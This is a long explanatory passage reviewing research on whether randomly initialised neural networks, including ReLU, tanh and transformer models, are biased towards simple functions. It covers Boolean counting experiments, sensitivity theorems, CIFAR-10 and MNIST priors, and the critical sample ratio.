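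The effect of depth depends on the activation function and the size of the weights. In the infinite-width limit, extra ReLU layers push random networks towards constant functions. In tanh networks, extra layers can do the opposite if the weights are large enough. With infinitely many layers, the chaotic regime begins at σ_w = 1. In ten-layer networks, Mingard and colleagues found that the prior over complexity, P(K), stayed roughly flat until σ_w reached about 1.5, and they expect the change to occur closer to 1 in deeper networks. A tanh network with a σ_w of 1.3 could therefore have a suitable simplicity bias at ten layers but lose it at a hundred.

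### The Ising analogy and the referees

Mingard and colleagues justify studying a seven-input network by comparing it to the Ising model of magnetism, which represents a magnet as a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. Real magnets are much more complicated, but the model captures how magnetism appears as a material cools. They intend the small network to keep only what is needed to study why networks generalise. When half the truth table is used as training data, 2^64 functions fit it perfectly, yet with ordinary weight settings the network learns simple targets well.

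The analogy with the Ising model is a good reason to study small networks, but a weaker reason to extrapolate from them. Physicists trust the Ising model because they have compared its predictions with real materials and have a theory of which details they can ignore. They can't ignore the number of dimensions. Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version in the 1920s, found no transition to a magnetised state, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in three dimensions either. The number of inputs could similarly affect a neural network's simplicity bias.

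In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature Communications* published for the 2025 paper, one anonymous referee called the combination of seven inputs, ten layers and 40 units per layer "extremely unrealistic" and thought the experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were not solid enough to make up for it. The referee proposed narrowing the title to the question of whether networks of exactly this size have an inbuilt Occam's razor.

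Some of this referee's objections were poor. For example, the referee insisted that Boolean functions should have real-valued outputs, which is not the usual definition. The authors replied that they had also tried larger networks and the infinite-width limit, with only minor differences, and that larger Boolean problems show the same effects with "less nice statistics". They also repeated the Ising comparison, but the referee did not change position. A second referee liked the toy problem and recommended publication, but asked the authors to give more prominence to their larger experiments.

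A third referee found the Boolean analysis sound but doubted that the basic puzzle was still open, because theorists can already calculate the generalisation error of infinitely wide networks from how well the target function aligns with the network's kernel. The authors replied that such calculations give the size of the error but don't explain why real tasks and networks are aligned. They added that they had long tried to extend their kind of explanation to functions with continuous outputs but had not yet succeeded, partly because the whole space of such functions is harder to survey. The referee accepted the reply and recommended publication.

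The counting argument depends on each output being one of a few discrete labels, but language models output probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues listed classification with more than two classes and regression (predicting a number) as future work.

Mingard and colleagues added a test with 128 Boolean inputs to the revised paper. This gives 2^128 input patterns, as many as there were functions in the original experiment. According to the reply in the *Peer Review File*, an ordinary network generalised on simple target functions but not on complex ones, and networks with a slightly larger σ_w did not generalise at all. The researchers present this as the same behaviour they saw in the smaller system.

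The test addresses extrapolation to more inputs, which the infinite-width argument does not cover. However, it measured how well trained networks generalise, not P(f), which is infeasible to measure at this size. Training could produce the same results by contributing its own simplicity bias. The failure at slightly larger σ_w may also mean that a larger input space tolerates less weakening of the bias, since at seven inputs the bias weakened gradually as σ_w rose from 1 to 8.

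### A theorem about many inputs

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) provide the best theoretical evidence on the number of inputs in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*. They studied how far one has to move from a given input before a typical random network's classification changes, rather than trying to calculate P(f).

Their inputs are strings of n bits, written as −1 and 1, and the sign of the network's output gives the class. Distance here means Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between two strings. De Palma and colleagues proved two results for wide networks with random Gaussian weights, using the Gaussian-process approximation:

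- For ReLU networks with many inputs, the average distance from an input to the nearest input in the other class is at least √(n / (2π ln n)).
- If one flips randomly chosen bits one after another, the average number of flips before the class changes grows in proportion to n.

For a function picked uniformly at random, by contrast, almost every input has at least one bit that changes its class when flipped. Flipping bits at random changes the class after two flips on average, however many bits the input has.

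A rough calculation explains the two growth rates. In a ReLU network without added constants, flipping one input bit changes the output by a random amount, about 2/√n times the output's typical size. Random changes partly cancel, so h random flips change the output by about 2√(h/n) times its typical size. At h = n/4, the change is as large as the output itself, and the sign is likely to change. A search for the nearest differently classified input can instead choose the most effective flip at each step. The largest of n random changes is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, and the chosen changes all move the output in the same direction, so about √(n / (8 ln n)) flips are enough, which is close to the proven result.

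The group checked the theory on random networks with two hidden layers of n ReLU units each. The formula for the nearest input matched from about 100 inputs upwards, with the constant in front within 1.5% of the predicted value. Random flipping took about 0.33n flips. These formulas give:

| Inputs, n | Flips to the nearest input in the other class | Random flips before the class changes |
|---|---|---|
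| 7 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 33 |
| 784 | 4.3 | 259 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 3,300 |
| Random function, any large n | 1 | 2 |

The top row shows that the theory is uninformative at the size used in the counting experiments. At seven inputs, the first formula gives less than one flip, which is impossible, and the second gives almost the same number as for a random function. The theorem becomes informative at input sizes too large for counting. So it is independent evidence that random ReLU networks keep some form of simplicity bias as the input grows, though it concerns a different kind of simplicity from the Boolean experiments.

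Individual cases vary a lot around these averages. In an exhaustive search with 150 inputs, flipping one well-chosen bit changed the class in 29% of cases. The distance also shrinks as a share of the input, from about 1.9% of the bits at n = 100 to 0.1% at n = 10,000. De Palma and colleagues connect this to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained network misclassify them.

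De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using MNIST images of 784 black or white pixels. The networks reached 98.8% accuracy on new images. For strings of random bits, the average distance to a change of class was still close to the 4.3 flips predicted for untrained networks. Real images were much further from a change of class. In a separate set of 20 trained networks, correctly classified test images were 10.5 flips away on average and misclassified ones 2.3. The insensitivity of random networks can therefore survive training, at least on this easy task. They note that it doesn't always survive, since a network trained to return the last bit of its input changes its answer when that bit is flipped.

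Insensitivity to small input changes is only one kind of simplicity. A very short program can compute parity, but flipping any one input bit changes its output. The theorem implies that random networks with n inputs almost never compute parity when n is large, and the paper gives the probability as exponentially small in n.

Insensitive functions can also be complicated. De Palma and colleagues write that all functions with their property have low Kolmogorov complexity, which must mean low compared with the maximum of about 2^n bits. Any function that a network with 1.2 million 32-bit weights computes has a complexity of at most about 39 million bits, plus a short program for running the network. That is negligible next to 2^784, the approximate maximum for n = 784, but a program of 39 million bits is not simple in the ordinary sense.

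The measure is also coarse in another way. For ReLU networks without added constants, the formula for the nearest input is the same at every depth, and it even holds for a perceptron with Gaussian weights, which has no hidden layers. This is some reassurance that the result extends to deeper networks, but it also means the measure can't distinguish a network that suits real tasks from one that can only draw a flat boundary between classes.

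The argument for scaling up is weaker for other activation functions. With tanh units and some choices of weight scale, the distance still grows as √(n / ln n), but the constant in front can shrink exponentially with depth, so a deep tanh network of realistic size may show little of the effect.

One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer saw the paper's reliance on the Gaussian approximation as its only weakness. Another warned that real networks could converge to the approximation slowly, and asked how the result would extend from binary inputs to colour images. De Palma and colleagues say the theorems may carry over to continuous inputs of a fixed length, with squared distance replacing the number of flips. Their results are about yes-or-no answers from fully connected networks, and theorems about transformers come from separate work.

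### How exact the slope has to be

Neither the bound nor De Palma's theorem determines the slope *a*, the rate at which a function's probability falls with its complexity. Small errors in *a* may be harmless for networks with seven inputs but serious for larger problems.

To illustrate, take the idealised model from the seven-input case again, with 2^K functions at each complexity K and probabilities proportional to 2^(−aK). It gives

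P(K) ∝ 2^((1−a)K)

At a = 1 this is flat, as the seven-input experiments roughly found. At a = 0.9 it doubles with every ten bits of complexity. On a table of 128 rows, the most complex functions together are then about 2^12.8, or 7,000, times as likely as the simplest. On a list of 1,000 labels, the factor is 2^100, or about 10^30. The same calculation for other slopes:

| Slope, a | 128 labels | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels |
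|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,000 | 10^30 | 10^301 |
| 0.99 | 2.4 | 1,000 | 10^30 |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 2 | 1,000 |

Training data can make up for some of this imbalance. Suppose the 40-bit target from the earlier overfitting example now has 100 training labels, and functions that nearly match it are again ignored. With a = 0.9 and 128 labels in all, the target's prior probability is about 10^14 times that of all the unrelated functions that fit, so the network learns the target. With 1,000 labels in all, the unrelated functions that fit are together about 10^12 times as probable as the target, and the network overfits. At a = 1, the target is far more probable than those functions in both cases.

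More training data would fix the second case, since a network with a = 0.9 needs roughly one extra training label for every ten labels added to the problem. That is practical for a list of 1,000 images, but not for a whole input space, which doubles with every added bit. With twenty Boolean inputs, the network would need about 105,000 of the million or so rows to learn the 40-bit target, compared with about 60 if a = 1.

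If one law holds for all functions and the most probable functions are also the simplest, the Boolean data are precise enough to exclude a slope of 0.9 for the small ReLU network. That slope would give the most frequent function a probability of about 1 in 70,000, whereas Zipf's law, which corresponds to a = 1 and fits the sample well, gives about 1 in 90. A slope of 0.99 would give about 1 in 140, which is difficult to rule out because the Zipf formula is already off by up to a factor of two between the top two ranks. Across the eight or so orders of magnitude in the sample, changing the slope from 1 to 0.99 changes the relative frequencies by only about 20%.

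The nearly flat histogram of P(K) at σ_w = 1 could also have come from a slope slightly below 1, since a slope of 0.99 would change P(K) by a factor of only 2.4 from one end to the other. With 1,000 labels, the same slope would change it by a factor of 1,000.

It is also uncertain how to convert the measured slopes into the a in this illustration. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that a and b change with the complexity measure. A slope plotted against Lempel-Ziv complexity is per unit of that measure, and the number of functions need not double with each unit.

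The coding theorem gives a theoretical reason to hope for a slope of exactly 1. Under this theorem, a universal computer (one that can run any program) fed random programs produces each output with probability 2^−K, up to a constant factor. The upper bound on P(f) comes from a simpler version of the theorem. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that neural networks may approximate the same distribution, but say the connection needs more theoretical work. A feedforward network of fixed size performs a fixed number of steps, so it can't run arbitrary programs. The two clearly differ on parity, which a universal computer would produce often and a random ReLU network with many inputs almost never produces.

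## Random networks labelling real images

A list of a network's labels for every possible image would be impossibly long, so the experiments on real images all use a fixed set, for example a thousand images. The researchers run a random network on the set and treat the resulting list of labels as the network's function.

### A list of labels in place of a function

Mingard and colleagues (2025) call the fixed set of training and test images a restricted domain. A function is any way of labelling all of these images. Only the highest-scoring class for each image counts, so two networks that give every image the same label represent the same function, even if their confidence differs.

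The list of labels leaves out the network's behaviour on every other input. Two networks that agree on the chosen images count as the same function even if they disagree about another image, or about a slightly shifted copy of one in the set. The probability of a list is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the complete functions that agree with it. In the earlier three-input example, sixteen functions agreed on the four rows in the training set. A high probability for those four labels wouldn't show which of the sixteen the networks compute most often.

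This loss is acceptable for studying test accuracy, because nearly all possible CIFAR-10 inputs look like static and no one needs a classifier to label them sensibly. The loss matters more for claims about unusual or deliberately altered images, which such a list doesn't cover.

### Calculating probabilities instead of counting them

Counting still fails on a restricted domain of useful size, because random networks would almost never produce the same list of 1,000 labels twice, except for very common lists. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian-process limit, in which a list's probability is the chance that the outputs have the matching pattern of signs. Calculating it mainly requires a 1,000 by 1,000 table of the correlations between the outputs for each pair of images. There is an exact formula for these correlations in fully connected ReLU networks. For convolutional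 networks, the group used other researchers' code.

With two images and a correlation of ρ, the chance that both get the same label is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. If ρ is 0, each of the four possible lists of labels has a probability of 25%. If ρ is 0.9, the two lists with matching labels each have a probability of about 43%, and the other two have about 7% each.

No such simple formula exists for 1,000 images, so the group tried two approximations. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the most likely set of outputs. Expectation propagation adjusts its Gaussian one image at a time until the averages and spreads match. The group also replaced the sharp cut-off between the classes with a gradual one, which is equivalent to adding independent noise to each output before taking its sign.

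The earlier comparison on ten MNIST digits also let the group check its two approximations against counted frequencies. Both correlated with the counts, but expectation propagation, which the group went on to use, seemed to overestimate probabilities. With 1,000 images, the group could only compare the approximations with each other, which would not reveal an error that both share. The counts also came from fully connected networks on handwritten digits, while the main image test used a convolutional network on colour photographs.

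### The CIFAR-10 plot

Valle Pérez and colleagues took 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images and drew 250 random weight settings for a four-layer convolutional network. They calculated the probability of each resulting list of labels and plotted it against the critical sample ratio (CSR), the share of images close to a decision boundary. More probable lists had lower CSRs. They wrote that the two measures "correlate remarkably well" and took this as a sign that more realistic networks also have a simplicity bias.

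Unlike counting, the Gaussian method can assign a probability to a list that would never appear twice. The Boolean plot had to leave such functions out.

However, all 250 lists came from random networks, so the plot contains no lists that such networks rarely produce. In 2020, Mingard and colleagues covered a wider range by constructing 100 labellings of an image set, with 0 to 10,000 errors each. The number of errors, the CSR and the calculated probability were all strongly correlated. But measuring the CSR of a labelling chosen in advance requires training a network to produce it. They acknowledge that their procedure introduces effects that don't come purely from the parameter-function map, and call CSR a "rough estimate" of complexity.

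### What CSR measures

Krueger and colleagues introduced CSR in 2017 to study how generalisation depends on complexity. CSR is the share of images in a sample that are critical, meaning that some other input within a distance r of the image gets a different label. In one version, the other input can differ from the image by up to r in every pixel value.

There are too many inputs near a CIFAR-10 image to check them all, so researchers have to search for one with a different label, and a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. The share of images that are critical also depends on r, rising from almost none when r is tiny to almost all when it is large enough, unless the network gives every input the same label. Neither the 2018 paper nor the preprint of the 2025 paper gives the value of r used for images.

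CSR also depends on inputs outside the restricted domain, because it describes how a particular network behaves around the images. The probability is that of a list of 1,000 labels, and two networks can produce the same list but have different CSRs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) explain in the preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that they used CSR because functions on these image sets have no easily calculated complexity measure that is independent of the network.

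The Boolean version shows how far CSR can be from description length. There, an input is critical if flipping one of its bits can change the output. For seven inputs:

| Function | What a description needs | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | almost nothing | 0% |
| 1 on a single row | the name of one row | 6% |
| 1 on ten scattered rows | about 48 bits to say which rows | at most 63% |
| Copy the first input | a few words | 100% |
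| Parity of all seven inputs | a short program | 100% |

A function that copies one of its inputs has the highest possible CSR, because flipping that input always changes the output. Yet Mingard and colleagues (2019) found that, for a random perceptron, such functions are more probable than any function with 47 ones in its truth table, even though their own truth tables have 64 ones and 64 zeros. They attribute this to simpler functions being available with 64 ones than with 47. Lempel-Ziv complexity can measure this kind of simplicity, but CSR can't.

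Across the whole Boolean sample, CSR still correlates with Lempel-Ziv complexity and with probability. Near-constant functions probably account for much of these correlations, since they score low on both complexity measures. It is unclear whether the measures also agree on images. As of 2023, Mingard and colleagues knew of no comparison of complexity measures on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

On images, CSR can also be too low. Suppose a network has memorised random labels for 1,000 photographs. Different photographs are usually far apart in pixel values, so all the decision boundaries could lie further than r from any image. The CSR would then be zero, even though describing the labels takes about 1,000 bits.

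### How much of the correlation comes from near-constant labels

Random networks often give nearly all inputs the same label, and this alone could produce a strong correlation between probability and CSR. Suppose, for example, that a network's outputs for any two images have a correlation of 1/2, whatever the images contain. Each output is then the sum of two random numbers with the same spread, one shared by all the images and one specific to that image. An image gets label 1 if the sum is positive.

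In this network, every number of 1s among 1,000 images, from 0 to 1,000, has the same probability, 1/1,001. The list with all 1s therefore has a probability of about 0.1%. About 3 × 10^299 lists have exactly 500 ones, and they split their 1/1,001 equally, so each has a probability of around 4 × 10^−303. The prior probabilities range over about 300 orders of magnitude, but they don't depend on the content of the images, so a list that separates animals from vehicles is exactly as likely as a random split with the same number of 1s.

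CSR would follow the same pattern. When the shared number is large, all the outputs are far from zero, so the labels are nearly all the same and few images lie near a boundary. When the shared number is close to zero, the labels are mixed and more images lie near a boundary. A plot of this network's probabilities against CSR could therefore look much like evidence of simplicity bias.

The correlations in a real network do depend on the images, so the CIFAR-10 plot may reflect more than this effect. Valle Pérez and colleagues controlled for the effect in their Boolean work by testing targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, but they report no such control for the CIFAR-10 plot. The lack of a reported control and the problems with CSR make the plot much weaker evidence than the Boolean one, where the probabilities came from counting and the complexity came from the complete truth table.

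### True labels compared with corrupted ones

The same paper contains a better test that doesn't use CSR. Valle Pérez and colleagues took 10,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They labelled images from the first five classes 0 and the rest 1, and calculated the prior probability of the entire list of correct labels. As they replaced more of the labels with random ones, the probability fell by many orders of magnitude.

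This result is good evidence that the prior favours the real labels over scrambled ones. A preference for near-constant labels can't explain it, because the true and corrupted lists both have roughly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Corruption also increases complexity, since random labels have no short description.

It is weaker evidence that the prior favours short descriptions in general. Similar images usually belong to the same class, so any prior that tends to give similar images the same label, as Gaussian kernels do, will favour true labels over scrambled ones. Estimates cited by Mingard and colleagues suggest why this tendency could be enough on easy image sets. MNIST images have 784 pixels but an effective dimension of only about 15, and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values but an effective dimension of about 35.

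One can estimate how probable the true labels are from the error bounds that Valle Pérez and colleagues published. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, a theorem that limits the expected test error ε of a learner that samples from the posterior:

ε ≤ 1 − exp(−[ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1))

Here P is the prior probability of the training labels, m is the number of training images, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. The more probable the labels were in advance, the lower the guaranteed error. Solving for P gives these rough values (any ordinary choice of δ changes the exponents by only a few units):

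| Images | Convolutional, 4 layers | Fully connected, 1 layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10^−620 | 10^−800 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10^−830 | 10^−900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10^−2,880 | 10^−3,160 |
| Any list, if all are equally likely | 10^−3,010 | 10^−3,010 |

On MNIST, the prior makes the true labels enormously more probable than they would be if every list of labels were equally likely. On CIFAR-10, the advantage is much smaller for the convolutional network, and the fully connected network makes the true labels less probable than coin flips would.

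That network still classified about 66% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly after training, so its bias was somewhat useful. The probability of a whole list of labels is the product of the probabilities of each label given the ones before it. A learner can therefore predict most labels correctly and still assign the list a lower probability than coin flips would, if it is too confident when it is wrong.

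The values also depend on the weight scale, which the group chose for each architecture. When they instead used the spread of weights they had measured in trained networks, about ten times smaller, the error bounds were above 50% at every level of corruption. Coin flips would give an error of roughly 50%, so a prior with that weight scale would have no advantage on these tasks.

### Changing the bias on MNIST and CIFAR-10

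Mingard and colleagues (2025) repeated their Boolean approach on images by varying the weight scale of tanh networks. They trained fully connected networks of three depths, with 200 units per layer, using ordinary SGD on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they classified every training image correctly. On both image sets, test error rose as the weight scale or the number of layers increased. Increasing either one pushes the networks further into the chaotic regime.

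To see how the prior changed with σ_w, they drew 20,000 random ten-layer networks, ran them on 1,000 MNIST images, and made a histogram of the CSRs. The histogram is their estimate of P(K), with CSR in place of K. Random networks had high CSRs far more often at σ_w = 2 than at σ_w = 1. The preprint also covers networks with two and five layers and weight scales of 4 and 8. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports only the test errors, not the prior.

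The shift in the histogram adds little independent evidence that complex functions, meaning those with long descriptions, have become more likely. Chaotic networks amplify small differences between inputs, and CSR measures how often small changes to an image alter its label, so more chaotic networks have a higher CSR almost by definition.

The histogram also can't show how strong the bias is, because nobody has counted how many labellings of 1,000 digits have a CSR of 10% or 20%. The MNIST data can show that one weight scale favours higher CSRs than another, but they can't show that either scale has the slope of 1 that the explanation for generalisation depends on.

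The group then trained 1,000 networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with the training labels correct, 25% corrupted, or 50% corrupted, and tested them on another 1,000 images. The networks with the stronger simplicity bias had clearly lower test errors when the labels were correct, but their advantage shrank as corruption increased. It had also shrunk in the Boolean networks as the targets became more complex. Corrupting 250 labels in ten classes adds roughly 800 bits of randomness, so the MNIST targets differ in complexity by any reasonable measure, even if CSR is a poor one.

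The descriptions of these experiments are not entirely consistent. The main text lists 1,000 training and 1,000 test images, and according to an appendix to the preprint, the networks learned all ten classes. Another appendix describes a two-class version of MNIST with 10,000 training and 100 test images.

A more important gap is that the image work doesn't predict how complex the trained functions will be, which was the group's best Boolean result. That prediction needs likelihoods, which measure how well functions of each complexity can fit the training data. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Mingard and colleagues write that they are "unable to directly calculate the likelihoods because these systems are too big". They argue instead that the strong similarities to the Boolean case suggest the same principles apply. The similarities are real, but the theory didn't predict the image results in advance.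 Also, as in the Boolean experiments, changing the weight scale affects more than the prior. According to the preprint, people don't normally train networks with tanh units in the chaotic regime.

All these measurements use small images. A photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 49 times as many colour values as a CIFAR-10 image. The Gaussian method could in principle handle such photographs, because the size of its correlation table depends on the number of images, not their resolution. But the existing estimates give some reason to doubt that the prior would strongly favour the correct labels for larger photographs. For the convolutional network, the advantage over coin flips drops from about 2,400 orders of magnitude on MNIST to about 130 on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets differ in many ways besides image size.

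## Randomly initialised transformers and language models

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, a language model generates text one token at a time, adding each new token to the input for the next. So "simple" could describe either the text the model produces or the function that maps every possible context to probabilities for the next token. P(f) is a prior over functions, but some of the best-known evidence on untrained language models is about the text.

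### Simple text and simple functions

A toy model shows how much the two can differ. Its only tokens are 0 and 1, and it reads the last seven tokens and always outputs the more probable next one (greedy decoding). It therefore computes a Boolean function of seven inputs, whose truth table has 128 rows. As it generates text, each new token and the six before it determine which row it uses next.

Suppose the next token is 1 if exactly one of the tokens six and seven places back is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function has a very short description. But unless the text starts with seven 0s, the text runs through all 127 other patterns of seven tokens before repeating, and a stretch of 100 tokens looks like coin flips. Now suppose instead that the function's truth table is irregular, except that seven 0s lead to another 0. Describing this function takes well over 100 bits, but a model that computes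 it and starts from seven 0s outputs 0 forever.

Repetition can also come from a short context. The toy model has only 128 possible contexts, so its text must eventually loop, and with an irregular truth table it usually does so within a few dozen tokens. GPT-2's context holds up to 1,024 tokens, so it isn't forced to loop in this way. However, 100 tokens of its text show which token it picks in only 100 contexts, and there are about 10^470 possible contexts of 100 tokens.

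Simple text is still some evidence of a simple function. A network that ignores its input has about the simplest function possible, and with greedy decoding it repeats a single token. But a network that responds to most other contexts in complicated ways could produce the same text.

Four studies of random transformers differ in which of the two they measure:

- Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measured functions, namely how random transformers classify strings of bits.
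- Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved theorems about functions of this kind and ran experiments alongside them.
- Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured text that GPT-2 generates before and after training.
- Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured functions in small fully connected networks, but text in GPT-2.

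### Random transformers on strings of bits

Bhattamishra and colleagues ran the experiment most similar to the Boolean counts. Their transformers read a string of bits and return a yes-or-no answer. They compared the transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a running memory.

Their main measure is average sensitivity divided by the length of the string. This is the chance that flipping one randomly chosen bit of a random string changes the answer. For strings of 20 bits:

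| Function | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0% |
| Copy the first bit | 5% |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | 18% |
| A coin flip for each row of the truth table | about 50% |
| Parity | 100% |

Copying one bit counts as simple under this measure, but gets the maximum score under the critical sample ratio. This measure also has a known baseline, which the MNIST histograms lacked. Nearly every function of 20 bits has a sensitivity within a tenth of a percentage point of 50%, so if random networks mostly fall well below that, they are biased towards insensitive functions.

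The group drew weights in four ways. Two gave very large weights, either uniform between −10 and 10 or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10. The other two were versions of Xavier initialisation, a common starting point for training, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 for a layer of 256 units. The strings had between 5 and 200 bits, but most of the main results are for 20 bits. For each combination of settings, such as depth and width, they sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks.

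With large weights, the transformers were heavily skewed towards very low sensitivity. The LSTMs were more sensitive, though still less so than functions picked uniformly at random. With Xavier initialisation, both designs had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. The designs therefore differed most when the weights were around a hundred times larger than those normally used to start training.

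The effects of size give some support for extrapolating to larger models. With weights drawn uniformly from a wide range, transformers became less sensitive as they got wider and as the strings got longer, while LSTMs stayed highly sensitive even at 200 bits. De Palma and colleagues' theorem implies a similar decline with length for fully connected ReLU networks. Adding layers made the transformers more sensitive, but even 12-layer transformers were much more skewed towards low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks.

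Some of this may again be a preference for near-constant answers. A function that returns 1 for only 1% of strings can't have a sensitivity above 2%, however irregularly those strings are distributed. For seven-bit strings, Bhattamishra and colleagues also measured the lopsidedness of the truth tables, the critical sample ratio and the size of the smallest logical expression, and found that sensitivity correlated significantly with all three. However, the main sensitivity distributions combine lopsided and balanced functions.

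The group also searched for parity on five bits, which is one of about 4.3 billion possible functions. Among 10 million small LSTMs with large weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity, over 100,000 times the rate for functions picked uniformly. This shows a strong bias towards the most sensitive function. None of 10 million transformers computed parity, but this result is less informative, because 10 million functions picked uniformly would almost certainly not include parity either.

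It is not clear why random transformers favour insensitive functions, but attention may be part of the reason. Attention combines information from different positions as a weighted average. The group found that in random transformers it behaved much like "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on a single position. Theorists have shown that transformers with hard attention can only compute functions of low average sensitivity. This explanation fits best when the network's weights are large, because large weights create large differences between attention scores.

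### Longer strings and the function FIRST

Kövér and colleagues studied how transformers behave as their input strings get longer. Their transformers give the answer at a final position, which attends to all N bits. The attention weights add up to 1, and if the network's own weights are bounded, no single bit can keep a large share of the attention as N grows. Flipping one bit therefore changes the activations at the final position by an amount proportional to 1/N, unless something magnifies the change.

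Layer normalisation, a standard component, can do that. It divides the values at each position by their standard deviation. If the values are almost equal, the division magnifies the tiny differences between them. Implementations usually add a small constant, ε, to the variance, which prevents division by zero and limits the magnification.

For any ε above zero, flipping one bit can move the network's output by at most C/N, where C is a constant that depends on the architecture, ε and the range of the weights. The theory requires the network to answer with some margin ξ, so that its output is at least ξ for "yes" and at most −ξ for "no". A flip that changes the answer must therefore move the output by at least 2ξ. This is impossible once N exceeds C/(2ξ), so the network can then compute only the two constant functions with that margin.

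With ε = 0, nothing limits the magnification, but random weights rarely produce much of it. The main theorem covers a transformer with L layers of width D whose weights come from a uniform distribution over a bounded region. With probability 1, for all sufficiently large N, there are at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with a sensitivity of zero, meaning that no single flip changes the answer. A version for certain Gaussian weights also holds. This is a real bias, because a function picked uniformly at random has only about one such string on average, however large N is, and about 37% of functions have none.

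The theorem is fairly weak evidence of simplicity, though. For the width and depth of the smallest GPT-2 (768 and 12), the formula gives about N^27. This is more than the total number of strings, 2^N, when N is below about 208, so the guarantee can't apply to strings that short. At 1,000 bits, it covers about 10^81 of the 10^301 possible strings, so a function could satisfy it and still agree with parity on almost all the others. For a narrow, deep network, such as one with width 64 and 12 layers, the exponent is negative and the theorem guarantees nothing.

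The experiments show a much stronger bias. Kövér and colleagues measured the sensitivities of random transformers with four initialisation schemes and many combinations of settings, and found them heavily skewed towards zero in every case. They suspect that the number of zero-sensitivity strings actually grows exponentially with N.

The theorem also implies that, on long enough strings, a random transformer almost surely fails to compute any function with too few zero-sensitivity strings. Parity has no such strings, and neither does FIRST, which copies the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. Kövér and colleagues describe both functions as provably unlearnable for long enough inputs, but when they trained transformers on inputs of moderate length, the networks failed on parity and learned FIRST reliably.

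They explain that the result is asymptotic and may take effect only at lengths beyond any input used in practice. A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If the first bit's attention score is 10 higher than that of each of the N other bits, its share of the attention is e^10/(e^10 + N), or about 22,000/(22,000 + N). That is 96% at 1,000 bits and 2% at a million. The length at which the share falls to a given level grows exponentially with the gap in scores, so a slightly larger gap increases that length a great deal.

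Whether zero volume makes a function unlearnable also depends on string length. At any fixed length, a network that copies the first bit with some margin will still do so after small changes to its weights, so such networks occupy nonzero volume. The set of networks that succeed at every length has zero volume. Average sensitivity is 1 for FIRST and N for parity, so at practical lengths it predicts the training results better than the number of zero-sensitivity strings does.

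FIRST also has close to the shortest possible description, so a theorem that groups it with parity is about a different kind of simplicity from the one in the Boolean counts.

### Which components produce the bias

Teney and colleagues changed the components of random networks one at a time. They mostly used fully connected networks with two continuous inputs between −1 and 1. They evaluated each network on a 64 by 64 grid of inputs and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture of its function. A smooth gradient means the function is simple, and something like television static means it is complex.

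Their main measure breaks the picture down into waves and takes their average frequency:

C(f) = Σ |f̃(k)|·|k| / Σ |f̃(k)|

where |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k. The group also calculated a similar average with polynomials in place of waves, and the size of the dictionary that a Lempel-Ziv compressor builds from the outputs. The three measures agreed closely. The main findings were:

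| Component | Complexity of the random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at any depth and weight scale |
| GELU, Swish and SELU (smoother relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth or weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation | no longer depends on weight scale |
| Residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | very low at any depth |
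| Gating (multiplying two internal signals) | higher, especially in deep networks or with large weights |
| Width | no effect |

Teney and colleagues conclude that each architecture favours some level of complexity and that popular components happen to make that level low, so simplicity bias is not inherent to neural networks. This agrees with what Mingard and colleagues found with tanh units, but covers many more designs. Teney's group also built an extreme example, a network whose random weights directly set the strength of waves of every frequency. Its functions looked like static, and it was practically useless for learning.

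Virtually all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, which seems to contradict the Boolean work, where the prior over complexity, P(K), was roughly flat on seven bits. The spacing of the inputs may explain the difference. Neighbouring points on the grid are only about 0.03 apart, so any fairly smooth function looks simple compared with random noise. Two different seven-bit strings differ by at least one whole bit, so the same kind of network can vary more between them.

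The group then trained networks to test whether the preferred complexity matters. They multiplied the input to every activation function by a constant, which changes the preferred complexity of tanh, Gaussian and sine networks without changing their weights. The task was to add several whole numbers and decide whether the sum's remainder after division by M was at most M/2. The labels alternate faster as M gets smaller. ReLU networks generalised when M was 10 but not when it was 7 or 4, even though they could fit the training data perfectly. Some of the other networks solved all three versions with the right constant, and the best constant was larger for smaller M. Other activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the complexity wasn't always enough.

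A bias towards low complexity can also lead a network to learn the wrong pattern. In another experiment, the training labels matched both a handwritten digit and the intensity of a coloured band beside it. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, while those biased towards medium complexity were best at recognising the digit.

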